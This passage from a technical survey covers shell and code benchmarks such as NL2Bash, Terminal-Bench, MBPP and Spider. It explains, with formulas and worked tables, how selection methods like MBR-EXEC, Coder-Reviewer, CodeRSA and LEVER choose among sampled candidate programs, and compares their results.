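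Other researchers have written new tasks instead of repairing old ones. *Execution-Based Evaluation of Natural Language to Bash and PowerShell for Incident Remediation* (2024) describes a platform that also runs multi-line scripts and commands for PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line language. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (2025) uses NL2Bash-EAbench, which has three sets of 50 Bash tasks, and each task has its own program to check the result. Writing a check for every task takes time, but it avoids having to decide whether two commands are equivalent.

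### Shell benchmarks in 2026

Most current shell benchmarks test agents, which are models that can run commands, read the results and continue until they finish a task. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), Terminal-Bench has become the standard one. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, such as compiling software, configuring a system or training a model. Each task has an instruction, a Docker environment, a reference solution and tests that check whether the agent completed it. The agent can use any commands to do so.

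Terminal-Bench still had faulty tasks, and version 2.1, announced in a May 2026 release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026), fixed 28 of the 89. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists three causes: outside software had changed since the tasks were written, time or memory limits were too tight for valid solutions, and some instructions didn't match the tests. Most of the representative systems scored higher after the fixes, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%.

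By autumn 2026, the best models solved most of these tasks. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 87.3% for GPT-6 Astra on October 1, and Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models. The score also depends on the software that connects the model to the computer. On Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with one such program and 78.2% with another. This gap makes it hard to rank models whose scores differ by a fraction of a point.

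The harder Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks. In its first published results, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 34.4%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 33.8%. Newer models have come out since, so the best score today is probably higher.

These scores don't directly measure the skill that NL2Bash was designed to test. An agent can look through the files, try a command and correct its mistakes, whereas a model tested on NL2Bash must write a single command without seeing any files. *TerminalWorld* (2026) also questions whether high scores on existing terminal benchmarks reflect people's routine command-line work.

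Some new benchmarks for single commands still don't run them. *KaliBench* (2026) tests whether models can write commands for cybersecurity tools. Its 5,000 test requests cover 1,642 tools, and its grader analyses the text of each command without running it.

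## How do selection methods choose one program from many?

A selection method scores each candidate program and submits the one with the best score. Each method relies on an assumption about how correct programs differ from incorrect ones, and it fails when that assumption is false.

### Likelihood

The simplest method picks the program that the model considered most probable. For a program with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and a prompt $C$, the total log-likelihood is

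$$\log P(p \mid C) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid C, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a long program scores badly even if every token was likely. The usual correction is to divide the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities by the number of tokens, $n$, which gives the average log-likelihood. This removes the length penalty but favors programs in which almost every token is easy to predict, especially repetitive ones.

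The table shows both problems with three invented candidates. For simplicity, all the tokens in a candidate have the same probability.

| Candidate | Tokens | Probability of each token | Probability of the whole program | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a `return` statement | 3 | 0.50 | 0.125 | −0.69 |
| Correct function | 30 | 0.90 | 0.042 | −0.11 |
| The same line over and over | 300 | 0.98 | 0.002 | −0.02 |

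The nearly empty program has the highest total likelihood and the repetitive one has the highest average likelihood, so neither method selects the correct function. Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of bad program among real Codex samples. They also found that accuracy could fall as they drew more samples, because a single bad program with a high score can displace a correct one.

Selecting by likelihood takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities while it writes. But some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, and they can be misleading in a language the model handles less well. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, used average likelihood to choose among circuit designs generated by six models. The chosen designs solved 35% of the problems, while greedy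 decoding with the same models solved 42%. They attribute the drop to the unfamiliar syntax, though part of it may come from sampling the candidates at a temperature of 1.

### Agreement between texts

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding compares the candidates with one another. It needs a loss $\ell(p,q)$, which measures how bad it would be to submit $p$ if $q$ were the right answer. Nobody knows the right answer at this stage, so the whole set of candidates $\mathcal P$ stands in for it:

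$$\hat p = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal P} \sum_{q \in \mathcal P} \ell(p, q)$$

Programs to which the model assigns a higher probability appear more often in the sample, so they carry more weight in the sum. Machine translation researchers used this rule long before Shi and colleagues applied it to code.

MBR-BLEU uses the loss $-\text{BLEU}(p,q)$, computed on tokens or characters, so it picks the candidate whose text is most similar to the others. It needs no sandbox, test inputs or token probabilities, and Shi and colleagues recommend it when the code can't be run. Its weakness is that programs with similar text can behave differently. If most candidates for the log-deletion request contain `-7` instead of `+7`, MBR-BLEU will probably choose one of them. A correct candidate that uses an unusual approach will also score badly because its text differs from the rest.

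An even simpler text comparison can work well. Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, count how many distinct tokens two candidates share, and pick the candidate with the highest average count. They illustrate the idea with an MBPP problem that asks for a string with certain characters removed:

```python
# 1: wrong, returns a list
return [char for char in string if char not in second_string]
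# 2: wrong, removes nothing
return ''.join([char for char in string])
# 3: right
return ''.join([char for char in string if char not in second_string])
```

If every word and symbol counts as a token, candidates 1 and 3 share 10 distinct tokens, 2 and 3 share 12, and 1 and 2 share 7. The totals for candidates 1, 2 and 3 are 17, 19 and 22, so the method selects candidate 3, the correct program, even though no other candidate behaves the same way. Each wrong candidate contains one part of the solution, and candidate 3 contains both.

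Jain and colleagues chose not to adjust the count for length. Repeating a token doesn't raise the count, but a long program with many different tokens might have an advantage. Their strongest version, Consensus-WUCS, gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigned higher probability, and multiplies the result by the exponential of the average log-likelihood.

### Agreement between outputs

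MBR-EXEC uses the same rule as MBR-BLEU but compares what the candidates do. Shi and colleagues run every candidate on a set of test inputs $\mathcal T$ and define the loss as

$$\ell_{\text{hard}}(p, q) = \max_{t \in \mathcal T} \mathbb{1}\left[p(t) \neq q(t)\right]$$

The loss between two programs is 0 if they give the same output on every test input and 1 otherwise. A program that crashes or exceeds the time or memory limit counts as different from every other program, including others that fail. If several candidates tie for the lowest loss, the method submits the one with the highest likelihood. The method needs test inputs but not the correct outputs.

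Suppose five candidates run on one input. Three return 5, one returns 7 and one crashes.

| Candidate | Output | Candidates it disagrees with | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | D, E | 2 |
| B | 5 | D, E | 2 |
| C | 5 | D, E | 2 |
| D | 7 | A, B, C, E | 4 |
| E | error | A, B, C, D | 4 |

A, B and C tie, so MBR-EXEC uses their likelihoods to choose which one to submit. In general, if $g$ of the $N$ candidates give the same outputs, each of those $g$ has a loss of $N - g$. The largest group therefore has the lowest loss, and MBR-EXEC with a hard loss amounts to a vote in which each candidate counts as one vote for its own output. AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, also ran its candidates on test inputs and chose from the largest group.

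The vote can go wrong if right and wrong programs give the same outputs on the inputs used. Shi and colleagues normally used only one input per problem. For the MBPP task of removing the first and last occurrence of a character, that input was the word `hello` with the letter `l`. With greedy decoding, Codex wrote a function that joins the text before the first occurrence to the text after the last, so it also deletes everything in between. On `hello` it returns `heo`, which is right, but removing `a` from `abcda` leaves an empty string instead of `bcd`. A correct program also returns `heo`, as does a program that deletes every `l`. All three would end up in the same group, and the choice among them would depend on likelihood.

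Better inputs don't help if the most common behaviour is wrong. *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* (To, Nguyen and Bui, 2023) tested the assumption that wrong programs rarely agree with one another. Pairs of wrong programs that matched on less than 10% of inputs were much more common than pairs with any higher level of agreement. The assumption is reasonable on average, but a misleading request can still cause most candidates to make the same mistake.

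### Partial agreement

With several test inputs, the hard loss treats two programs that differ on one input the same as two that differ on all of them. Shi and colleagues also tried a soft loss, which is the share of inputs on which the outputs differ:

$$\ell_{\text{soft}}(p, q) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal T} \mathbb{1}\left[p(t) \neq q(t)\right]$$

The next example has three inputs. Candidate A is right, B and C each make one mistake, and D and E always return 0.

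| Candidate | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total hard loss | Total soft loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 2.67 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 31 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 25 | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The hard loss chooses D or E, the only two programs that agree on everything. The soft loss chooses A because B and C partly agree with it. The soft loss can also choose wrongly, by preferring a nearly right program to a fully right one. MBPP gives no credit for a program that is only nearly right.

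Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) give a statistical argument for the soft loss in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*. Suppose two programs agree on 80% of all inputs. On ten random inputs, the soft comparison usually gives an agreement between 0.7 and 0.9. The hard comparison gives 0 about 89% of the time and 1 otherwise, so it depends much more on which inputs are drawn. Menet and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared mean of an estimate divided by its variance. They prove that with $m$ random test suites, the soft estimate's ratio is at least $m^2$ times higher.

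In the same paper's experiments, hard scores ranked correct programs slightly better than soft scores, but they were so much noisier that soft scores generally selected better programs.

To and colleagues reached a similar method from a different direction. They sort the candidates into groups with identical outputs and compute the overlap $I_{ij}$, the share of inputs on which groups $i$ and $j$ agree. Each group's score is

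$$R_i = \sum_j I_{ij} V_j$$

where $V_j$ measures how much to trust group $j$. If $V_j$ is the number of candidates in the group, then $R_i$ is $N$ minus the total soft loss, so the method makes the same choice as MBR-EXEC with a soft loss, apart from how it treats errors. On HumanEval, adding the overlap to a plain count of group sizes raised accuracy by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points across six models. For one Codex model, the score went from 59.4% to 65.8%, and to 69.7% when $V_j$ also took account of how many model-written tests the group passed.

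Shi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two losses on MBPP, where they had at most three inputs per problem. So few inputs leave less partial agreement to measure.

### Where the test inputs come from

Outside a benchmark, someone or something has to supply the inputs. Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, compared four sources on HumanEval+, using the same candidates each time. In their preferred method, a language model first lists ten kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then writes five examples of each. For one Gemini model, the accuracy depended mostly on the source:

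| Source of inputs | Accuracy across three voting rules |
|---|---|
| Model lists kinds of input, then writes examples | 96.5–97.9% |
| Model writes inputs directly | 94.4–95.8% |
| Random values of the right type | 88.7–89.4% |
| Examples in the problem description | 85.9–86.6% |

The three rules were a vote among groups of candidates with identical results, a vote weighted by how often each candidate ran without an error, and a soft form of MBR-EXEC. Across 18 combinations of model, reasoning setting and benchmark, the identical-results vote did not differ statistically significantly from either of the others. One reason is that typically 38 to 48 of the 50 candidates behaved identically, which left little for a better rule to improve. The result may not carry over to weaker models, whose candidates vary more.

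Jiang and colleagues count two candidates as agreeing if they raise the same type of error, whereas Shi and colleagues never count failures as agreement. Treating matching errors as agreement makes sense when a model generates the inputs, because some inputs will be invalid and a correct program may well raise an error on them. When the inputs are valid but the candidates are weak, it would allow a broken program to be selected because many others raise the same type of error.

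The vote among identical results still selected a wrong candidate in 119 cases where a correct one existed. In those cases, the largest group had only about 26 of the 50 candidates on average. The greedy answer was right in 88 of the 119 cases.

### The executability filter

An executability filter runs the candidates and discards those that fail to execute. Any of the methods in this section can then choose among the rest. The filter needs inputs and a sandbox, but it doesn't compare outputs, so it works when outputs are hard to compare, as with charts.

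For MBR-EXEC with a hard loss, the filter makes a difference only when no two working candidates agree. If the outputs are 5, 7 and an error, all three candidates have a loss of 2, and the likelihood tie-break could choose the one that crashed unless the filter removes it. The filter matters more for likelihood and MBR-BLEU, which don't otherwise test whether a program runs.

A filter can't remove programs that run without errors but do nothing useful, such as a function that only returns. It can also discard good programs if the inputs are bad. Jiang and colleagues tested a baseline that discarded any candidate that raised an error on any of the 50 generated inputs, then took a vote among the rest. It scored 44% to 77% on HumanEval+, while submitting the first candidate with valid syntax scored 91% to 97%. Sometimes every candidate raised an error on at least one input, so the baseline had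 nothing left to submit.

### Tests written by a model

A test adds an expected output to an input. The benchmark's own tests are off limits, but a model can write new ones from the request. CodeT, a method from 2022, groups candidates that pass exactly the same generated tests and gives each group the score

$$\text{number of candidates in the group} \times \text{number of tests they pass}$$

Suppose six candidates all pass the same three tests, and four others all pass the same six tests. The groups score 18 (6 × 3) and 24 (4 × 6), so the smaller group wins, although a plain vote would have chosen the larger one.

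To and colleagues point out that CodeT can group together programs that behave differently, because it records only whether a program passes each test, not what it outputs when it fails. The method also depends on the quality of the tests. In the Verilog experiments by Yang, Hu and colleagues, CodeT averaged 54.7% across nine models when each model wrote its own tests and 59.2% when GPT-5 wrote them. Greedy decoding averaged 54.0%. Tests are hard to write for some tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that a new test for a SQL query requires a new database.

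Menet and colleagues got better results by picking the candidate that passed the largest share of generated tests. With GPT-OSS-120B on a set of quantum-programming problems, this method solved 54.1%, compared with 42.0% for a random pick and about 47% for MBR-EXEC. But their version of MBR-EXEC compared only which tests the candidates passed, so it had less information than a vote on the actual outputs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that selecting by generated tests is better than voting on outputs.

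Recent methods try to make better use of the tests or inputs. *ACES* (2026) uses the table of passes and failures to work out which generated tests are informative and which are misleading. *S\*: Test Time Scaling for Code Generation* (2025) first has the model debug its candidates, then generates inputs suited to the candidates being compared. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* automatically generates large numbers of inputs (fuzzing) and groups the candidates by how they behave. MBR-EXEC remains a common baseline. For example, *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) includes both its hard and soft versions.

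### Coder-Reviewer reranking

Zhang and colleagues designed their method to deal with the degenerate programs that likelihood prefers. For a request $x$ and a program $y$, Coder-Reviewer reranking picks the candidate with the highest value of

$$p(y \mid x)\; p(x \mid y)$$

The "Coder" part, $p(y \mid x)$, is the likelihood of the program given the request. The "Reviewer" part, $p(x \mid y)$, is the likelihood of the request given the program. To compute it, the researchers reverse the prompt so that the program comes first, then add up the log-probabilities of the words in the request. The same model computes both likelihoods, so no extra training is needed, but each candidate requires another run of the model. A normalised version uses average log-likelihoods for both parts.

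Suppose the request in the example with three invented candidates has ten tokens. A bare `return` gives almost no information about the request, so each request token might have a probability of 0.1. The correct function makes the request easier to predict, so each token might have a probability of 0.4. The bare `return` had a Coder score three times as high as the correct function's, but the correct function has a Reviewer score $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as high as the bare `return`'s. The correct function therefore has the higher product of the two scores.

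By Bayes' rule, the product is proportional to $p(y \mid x)^2 / p(y)$, because $p(x)$ is the same for every candidate. The method therefore penalises programs that are likely regardless of the request. Zhang and colleagues show that this is a case of maximum mutual information, an older technique for stopping chatbots from giving generic replies.

To test the method, they added three useless programs to Codex's samples for MBPP problems. One had only a `return` statement, another printed the numbers from 1 to 50 with a separate `print` line for each, and the third had only a comment repeating the request. They then measured how high each selection score ranked these programs, using the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a program always comes first and 0.1 if it always comes tenth.

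| Selection score | Useless program it tended to rank highly |
|---|---|
| Total likelihood (Coder) | Only a `return` statement |
| Average likelihood (normalised Coder) | Prints 1 to 50 |
| Reviewer alone | Copies the request into a comment |
| Coder-Reviewer, with or without normalisation | Less biased than its separate parts |

The Reviewer gives an undeservedly high score to a program that copies the request, because the copy makes the request very easy to predict. The combined score does better because a candidate has to do reasonably well on both parts.

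Planting bad programs shows that the biases exist but not how often they matter, so Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of removing such programs from ordinary samples. They discarded empty functions and repetitive programs, meaning those that a standard compression tool could shrink to less than a quarter of their size. They also stripped out comments and the text of printed messages. On HumanEval, skipping these steps lowered the score by 7.1 points for total likelihood, 3.5 for Coder-Reviewer and 1.2 for a random pick.

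Coder-Reviewer also depends on the model being able to predict requests from code. On the Verilog problems, it did no better than average likelihood.

### Comparing the request with alternatives

Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, take the reversed prompt further. Their method, CodeRSA, comes from a theory of how listeners interpret vague remarks by considering what else the speaker could have said. The model writes a new instruction $I_i$ describing what each candidate $c_i$ does. For each pair of candidates, the method then computes

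$$\Delta_{ij} = \left[\log P(c_i \mid I_0) - \log P(c_i \mid I_j)\right] - \left[\log P(c_j \mid I_0) - \log P(c_j \mid I_i)\right]$$

where $I_0$ is the original request. Candidate $i$ wins the pair if the result is positive.

Suppose the request is to remove the first and last occurrence of a character. One candidate program does this, and another removes every occurrence. The request fits the first program much better than the instruction "remove every occurrence" does. For the second program, the request fits no better than the instruction "remove the first and last occurrence", which has the same meaning. The first program therefore wins. The final score combines a candidate's share of wins with its average log-likelihood under all the instructions, after putting both on the same scale.

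CodeRSA had higher average accuracy than total likelihood, Coder-Reviewer and Consensus-WUCS in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Both parts of its score seem necessary. With Llama-3-8B on HumanEval+, the share of wins alone gave 40.1% accuracy and the average likelihood alone gave 32.9%, slightly below a random pick, but together they gave 47.8%. Like Coder-Reviewer, CodeRSA never runs the code, so it can miss mistakes that running the code once would reveal.

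### Trained verifiers

*LEVER* (Ni, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a candidate program is correct, given the request, the program and the result of running it. The result can be informative even when the correct answer is unknown. For example, if someone asks how many students there are, a list of names must be wrong.

LEVER first removes duplicate programs. It multiplies each remaining program's likelihood by the verifier's probability, then adds up these products for all programs with the same result:

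$$R(x, y) = \sum_{y' :\, E(y') = E(y)} P_{\text{LM}}(y' \mid x)\; P_\theta\left(\text{correct} \mid x, y', E(y')\right)$$

Here $E(y)$ is the result of running $y$. Ni and colleagues give an example in which the question is how many students are between 20 and 30 years old:

| Query | Result | Likelihood | Verifier | Product | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the names | John, … | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
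| Counts the names | 5 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Counts the rows | 5 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Uses a column that doesn't exist | error | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Likelihood alone would choose the first query. LEVER chooses at random between the two that return 5.

Ni and colleagues created training data for the verifiers by sampling programs for problems with known answers, running the programs and labelling each one right or wrong. The verifiers were about 0.5% of the size of the largest code model. They improved on the code models' unaided results with as few as 250 training problems, though more data helped.

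The most common reason for failure was that no candidate was correct, which no selection method can fix. The second most common was that a wrong program's result had the same type and range as the right one's, so the result did little to distinguish them. In SQL, adding up the scores of programs that return the same result can also favor a wrong answer, because many different wrong queries return 0 or an empty table and their combined score may exceed the right answer's.

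A verifier that only reads code can be inconsistent. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that language-model judges gave opposite verdicts on two counter circuits that behave identically. In their method, EAHC, a trained judge scores each candidate without seeing test results. EAHC then groups candidates by their results on generated tests, gives every member of a group the same judge score, and combines that score with the share of tests passed. It averaged 65.1% on one Verilog benchmark, compared with 54.0% for greedy decoding and 71.3% for the oracle.

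*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) uses labelled examples to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with correct code, then ranks new candidates by how strongly each one produces that pattern. This method needs no separate judge, and no tests when choosing, but it does need access to the model's internals.

### What each method needs

| Method | Token probabilities | Running the candidates | Other requirements |
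|---|---|---|---|
| Total or average likelihood | Yes | No | None |
| MBR-BLEU | No | No | None |
| Consensus-WUCS | Yes | No | None |
| MBR-EXEC | Only for ties | Yes | Test inputs |
| Functional overlap | No | Yes | Test inputs; the full version also needs generated tests |
| CodeT | No | Yes | Generated tests |
| Coder-Reviewer | Yes | No | Another model run per candidate |
| CodeRSA | Yes | No | A new instruction per candidate |
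| LEVER | Yes | Yes | Inputs and labelled training problems |
| EAHC | No | Yes | Generated tests and a trained judge |

Selection methods vary widely in computing time. Cao and colleagues timed four methods with ten candidates per problem on one graphics processor, excluding the time to generate the candidates. Likelihood and Consensus-WUCS each took 0.22 seconds per problem, Coder-Reviewer 0.42 and CodeRSA 3.16. CodeRSA scores every candidate under every instruction, so doubling the number of candidates roughly quadruples the work. Running code can take longer but may still be a small part of the total time. Jiang and colleagues ran 50 candidates on 50 inputs in 10 to 30 seconds per problem, while the language model took 90 to 700 seconds.

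MBR-EXEC can run on MBPP because the assertions contain inputs, and on Spider because every question has a database. NL2Bash has neither inputs nor files, so the method that Shi and colleagues call MBR-EXEC on that benchmark is a form of MBR-BLEU that uses a parser in place of the executability check.

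## What happened when selection methods were compared on the three benchmarks?

No selection method came first on all three benchmarks. On MBPP and Spider, the better methods clearly beat a single randomly chosen program, often by ten points or more. The better methods differ much less from each other, and some of those differences could easily be due to which problems the benchmark happens to contain. On NL2Bash, the scores measure only how closely the chosen commands resemble the reference commands.

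### The first comparison

Shi and colleagues took all their candidates from one Codex model, code-davinci-001, at a temperature of 0.3. For the main results they drew 125 programs per problem, used MBR-EXEC to choose from 25 at a time, and averaged the five scores. MBR-EXEC ran each candidate on one test input and treated any run longer than ten seconds as a failure.

On Spider, a single sampled program returned the right result 48.5% of the time, a greedily decoded one 50.8%, and the one chosen by MBR-EXEC 63.6%. Zhang and colleagues later drew new samples from the same model at a temperature of 0.4, and their results for picking a sample at random give a rough baseline for MBPP and NL2Bash. Their random pick scored 46.0% on Spider, fairly close to the earlier 48.5%.

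| | MBPP: problems solved (%) | Spider: questions answered correctly (%) | NL2Bash: character BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick (from the later study) | 46.9 | 46.0 | 55.2 |
| MBR-EXEC on 25 greedy programs | 56.0 | 62.1 | 58.4 |
| MBR-EXEC on 25 sampled programs | 58.2 ± 0.3 | 63.6 ± 0.8 | 58.5 ± 0.3 |

MBR-EXEC scored about 11 points higher than greedy decoding on MBPP and about 13 points higher on Spider. On NL2Bash, where a parser and token-level BLEU were used instead of running the commands, it added about three BLEU points.

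The middle row shows that much of the gain came from voting among programs generated with different solved examples. The researchers wrote 25 prompts, each with different examples, and generated one greedy program from each. On Spider, voting among those programs raised the score from 50.8% to 62.1%, and random sampling added only 1.5 points more. The choice of examples also matters a lot without voting. Greedy scores on Spider had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, which must come mostly from the examples because greedy decoding is not random.

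Shi and colleagues also compared MBR-EXEC with total likelihood, average likelihood and MBR-BLEU. MBR-EXEC did best on all three benchmarks, by the widest margins on MBPP and Spider. MBR-BLEU was a strong alternative on all three.

The oracle scored far higher than every selection method. Given enough candidates, it also beat the best systems of the time that had trained on each benchmark's own examples. The trained system was hard to beat on Spider, where it was the state of the art, but easy to beat on NL2Bash, where it was a fine-tuned GPT-2, an old model by 2022.

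### Samples, temperature and test inputs

Most methods improved with more candidates, but average likelihood got steadily worse because it scores repetitive programs highly. When Zhang and colleagues removed the most repetitive programs before applying any method, average likelihood held up better on short Python functions. Total likelihood still began to lose accuracy after five or ten samples.

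MBR-EXEC did reasonably well at any sampling temperature below 0.5. As the temperature approached 1, every selection method's score fell sharply on MBPP and Spider, presumably because too few candidates were correct for any method to select them. On NL2Bash, selection by average likelihood did better at higher temperatures. Shi and colleagues recommend staying below 0.5, although their advice is for batches of this size from this model.

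On MBPP and NL2Bash, splitting 15 solved examples across several prompts of three each gave clearly better results than putting all 15 in one prompt, even when the researchers shuffled the order of the 15.

MBPP has three assertions per problem, so the researchers could also test whether MBR-EXEC benefits from more inputs. Two inputs clearly beat one at every sample size, but a third made no significant difference. MBR-EXEC compared the candidates on inputs from the same assertions later used to grade the chosen program, so someone who has to invent their own inputs might gain less.

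### Coder-Reviewer on the same benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues kept the prompts and metrics of the earlier study, including character-level BLEU for NL2Bash, but tested eight models: three versions of Codex, two sizes of InCoder and three of CodeGen. They drew 125 programs per problem. In each of 50 rounds, they picked 25 of these at random and applied every method, then averaged the results across rounds. Before selection, they discarded empty and repetitive programs and applied an executability filter, which on NL2Bash again checked only whether the command could be parsed.

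The table gives the results for Codex002, the strongest model.

| Method | MBPP (%) | Spider (%) | NL2Bash (character BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 58.1 | 65.2 | 60.0 |
| Total likelihood | 60.2 | 74.1 | 57.4 |
| Average likelihood | 60.7 | 69.9 | 61.3 |
| Reviewer alone | **66.9** | 67.5 | 63.3 |
| Coder-Reviewer | 66.4 | 74.5 | 61.9 |
| Coder-Reviewer, normalised | 66.2 | 71.0 | **63.7** |
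| MBR-EXEC | 63.0 | **75.2** | 57.4 |

A different method scores best on each benchmark. The Reviewer score, which measures how well a program predicts the request, ranks first on MBPP but is only 2.3 points better than a random pick on Spider. Total likelihood comes within about a point of the best score on Spider, but it beats a random pick by only two points on MBPP and does worse than one on NL2Bash. Coder-Reviewer is the most consistent, because it is close to the top on both execution-graded benchmarks and above average on NL2Bash.

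The order also depends on the model. The next table counts how often each method had the highest score across the eight models.

| Best method | MBPP | Spider | NL2Bash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder-Reviewer, either version | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Reviewer alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total or average likelihood | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| MBR-EXEC | 5 | 1 | 0 |

On MBPP, Coder-Reviewer beat MBR-EXEC with all three Codex models and lost to it with the other five models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that differences in training make the CodeGen models worse at predicting a request from a program. The counts are also slightly biased toward Coder-Reviewer because they include two versions of it and only one of MBR-EXEC.

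Even the best methods left many correct programs unselected. The researchers' code release, *coder reviewer reranking* (2022), includes sample output for Codex002 on the hand-checked MBPP problems. A random pick without the filter scored 55.6%, MBR-EXEC 63.9%, Coder-Reviewer 64.4% and the oracle 78.9%. Filtering and Coder-Reviewer together gained 8.8 of the 23.3 points between the random pick and the oracle, or 38%.

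With 100 candidates from Codex002, CodeT, which generates its own tests, scored 67.7% on those problems and Coder-Reviewer scored 64.7%. CodeT did slightly worse than Coder-Reviewer with the largest InCoder and CodeGen models. The comparison isn't exact, because the CodeT scores came from an earlier paper and the two methods ran the candidates on different inputs.

### How much comes from removing programs that fail?

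MBR-EXEC avoids programs that fail to run and prefers programs whose output many others share. Shi and colleagues separated these two effects by adding a filter to the simpler methods that removes programs that fail to run. The filter helped all of them on both MBPP and Spider. On Spider, selection by total likelihood with the filter beat MBR-EXEC at every sample size.

The results from Zhang and colleagues for the same Codex model show the size of the effect.

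| Method | MBPP: all candidates | MBPP: after the filter | Spider: all candidates | Spider: after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 46.9 | 51.6 | 46.0 | 57.1 |
| Total likelihood | 49.8 | 55.1 | 56.8 | 64.3 |
| Average likelihood | 50.6 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 63.2 |
| Reviewer alone | 53.1 | 57.4 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Coder-Reviewer | 55.2 | 59.4 | 56.5 | 65.3 |

Filtering out programs that fail to run raises the score by four to five points on MBPP and seven to eleven on Spider. MBR-EXEC scored 58.6% on MBPP and 63.2% on Spider. On Spider, a user could therefore run each query once, discard the ones that fail, submit the most probable of the rest, and do at least as well as MBR-EXEC.

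This result has held up fairly well with other models. Filtered likelihood beat MBR-EXEC on Spider for five of the eight models and led by an average of 0.6 points across all eight, so the two are about equal. Ni and colleagues made a similar comparison in their LEVER experiments, using a majority vote among queries that ran without an error. With InCoder-6B, the vote answered 37.4% of Spider's questions correctly and filtered likelihood answered 41.2%. With CodeGen-16B, the scores were 37.1% and 37.7%.

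Comparing outputs does help on MBPP, where MBR-EXEC beat filtered likelihood with all eight models, by 2.3 to 5.8 points. One possible reason for the difference from Spider is that unrelated wrong SQL queries often return the same trivial result.

On NL2Bash, the parser check never changed a score by more than one point for any method or model, probably because most sampled commands were already well formed.

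### Two scores for MBR-EXEC on NL2Bash

The two studies disagree about MBR-EXEC on NL2Bash. With the same Codex model, Shi and colleagues report 58.5, while Zhang and colleagues report 48.3, which is below the 55.2 for a random pick. The two studies' MBR-EXEC scores on MBPP and Spider are within half a point of each other, so different samples or a slightly higher temperature are unlikely to explain the ten-point gap on NL2Bash.

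The two studies probably compared commands in different ways, although they used the same name for the method. In the later study, MBR-EXEC's score on NL2Bash was within 0.7 points of filtered total likelihood's for all eight models, and identical for three of them. This would happen if comparing commands nearly always produced a tie, because MBR-EXEC breaks ties by likelihood. Comparing them by BLEU, as in the original study, would rarely produce ties.

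With this model, the normalised Coder-Reviewer score on NL2Bash was 59.9. That is almost 12 points above MBR-EXEC if the later figure for MBR-EXEC is right, but only 1.4 points above if the original figure is.

### LEVER on Spider and MBPP

Ni and colleagues tested LEVER, which trains a separate verifier, on Spider and MBPP but not on NL2Bash. They drew 50 candidates per Spider question and 100 per MBPP problem from Codex002. For comparison, they copied the scores for MBR-EXEC and Coder-Reviewer from Zhang and colleagues.

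| Method | Spider, development questions (%) | MBPP, test problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 75.3 | 62.0 |
| Executability filter, then likelihood | 77.3 | 60.2 |
| MBR-EXEC (copied) | 75.2 | 63.0 |
| Coder-Reviewer on Spider, Reviewer alone on MBPP (copied) | 74.5 | 66.9 |
| LEVER | 81.9 | 68.9 |

The copied rows come from different candidates, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the selection methods. On Spider, a single greedy query in the LEVER experiments did as well as MBR-EXEC had done in the earlier study. MBR-EXEC still helped in that study, where it scored 75.2%, compared with 62.8% for a random, unfiltered query from the same model. The LEVER prompts contained eight solved examples instead of three, which probably produced better queries before any selection.

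LEVER can be compared fairly only with the first two rows, which use the same model and prompts. It beat filtered likelihood by 4.6 points on Spider and 8.7 on MBPP, and greedy decoding by 6.6 points on Spider and 6.9 on MBPP. When the verifier was not given the programs' results, LEVER's score fell by 3.0 points on Spider and 5.6 on MBPP. Reducing the number of candidates from 50 to 10 lowered its Spider score by 1.8 points.

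On MBPP, filtered likelihood did slightly worse than greedy decoding. Comparing a selection method only with a random sample can therefore make the method look more useful than it is, because someone who wanted just one program would normally use greedy decoding or sample at a low temperature.

LEVER's Spider score may be a little too high. The researchers used the development questions to choose which type of verifier to train, then reported the final score on the same questions. On MBPP, they made the choice on 90 development problems and also reported results on 500 separate test problems. LEVER led greedy decoding by 14.3 points on the development problems but by 6.9 on the test problems. Some of that drop may be chance, since a score on 90 problems is very imprecise.

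LEVER's verifier was also trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, an advantage the other methods lacked. The gains from LEVER were largest for weak models. With InCoder-6B on Spider, greedy decoding scored 24.1%, filtered likelihood 41.2%, LEVER 54.1% and the oracle 71.6%.

### Are the gaps larger than chance?

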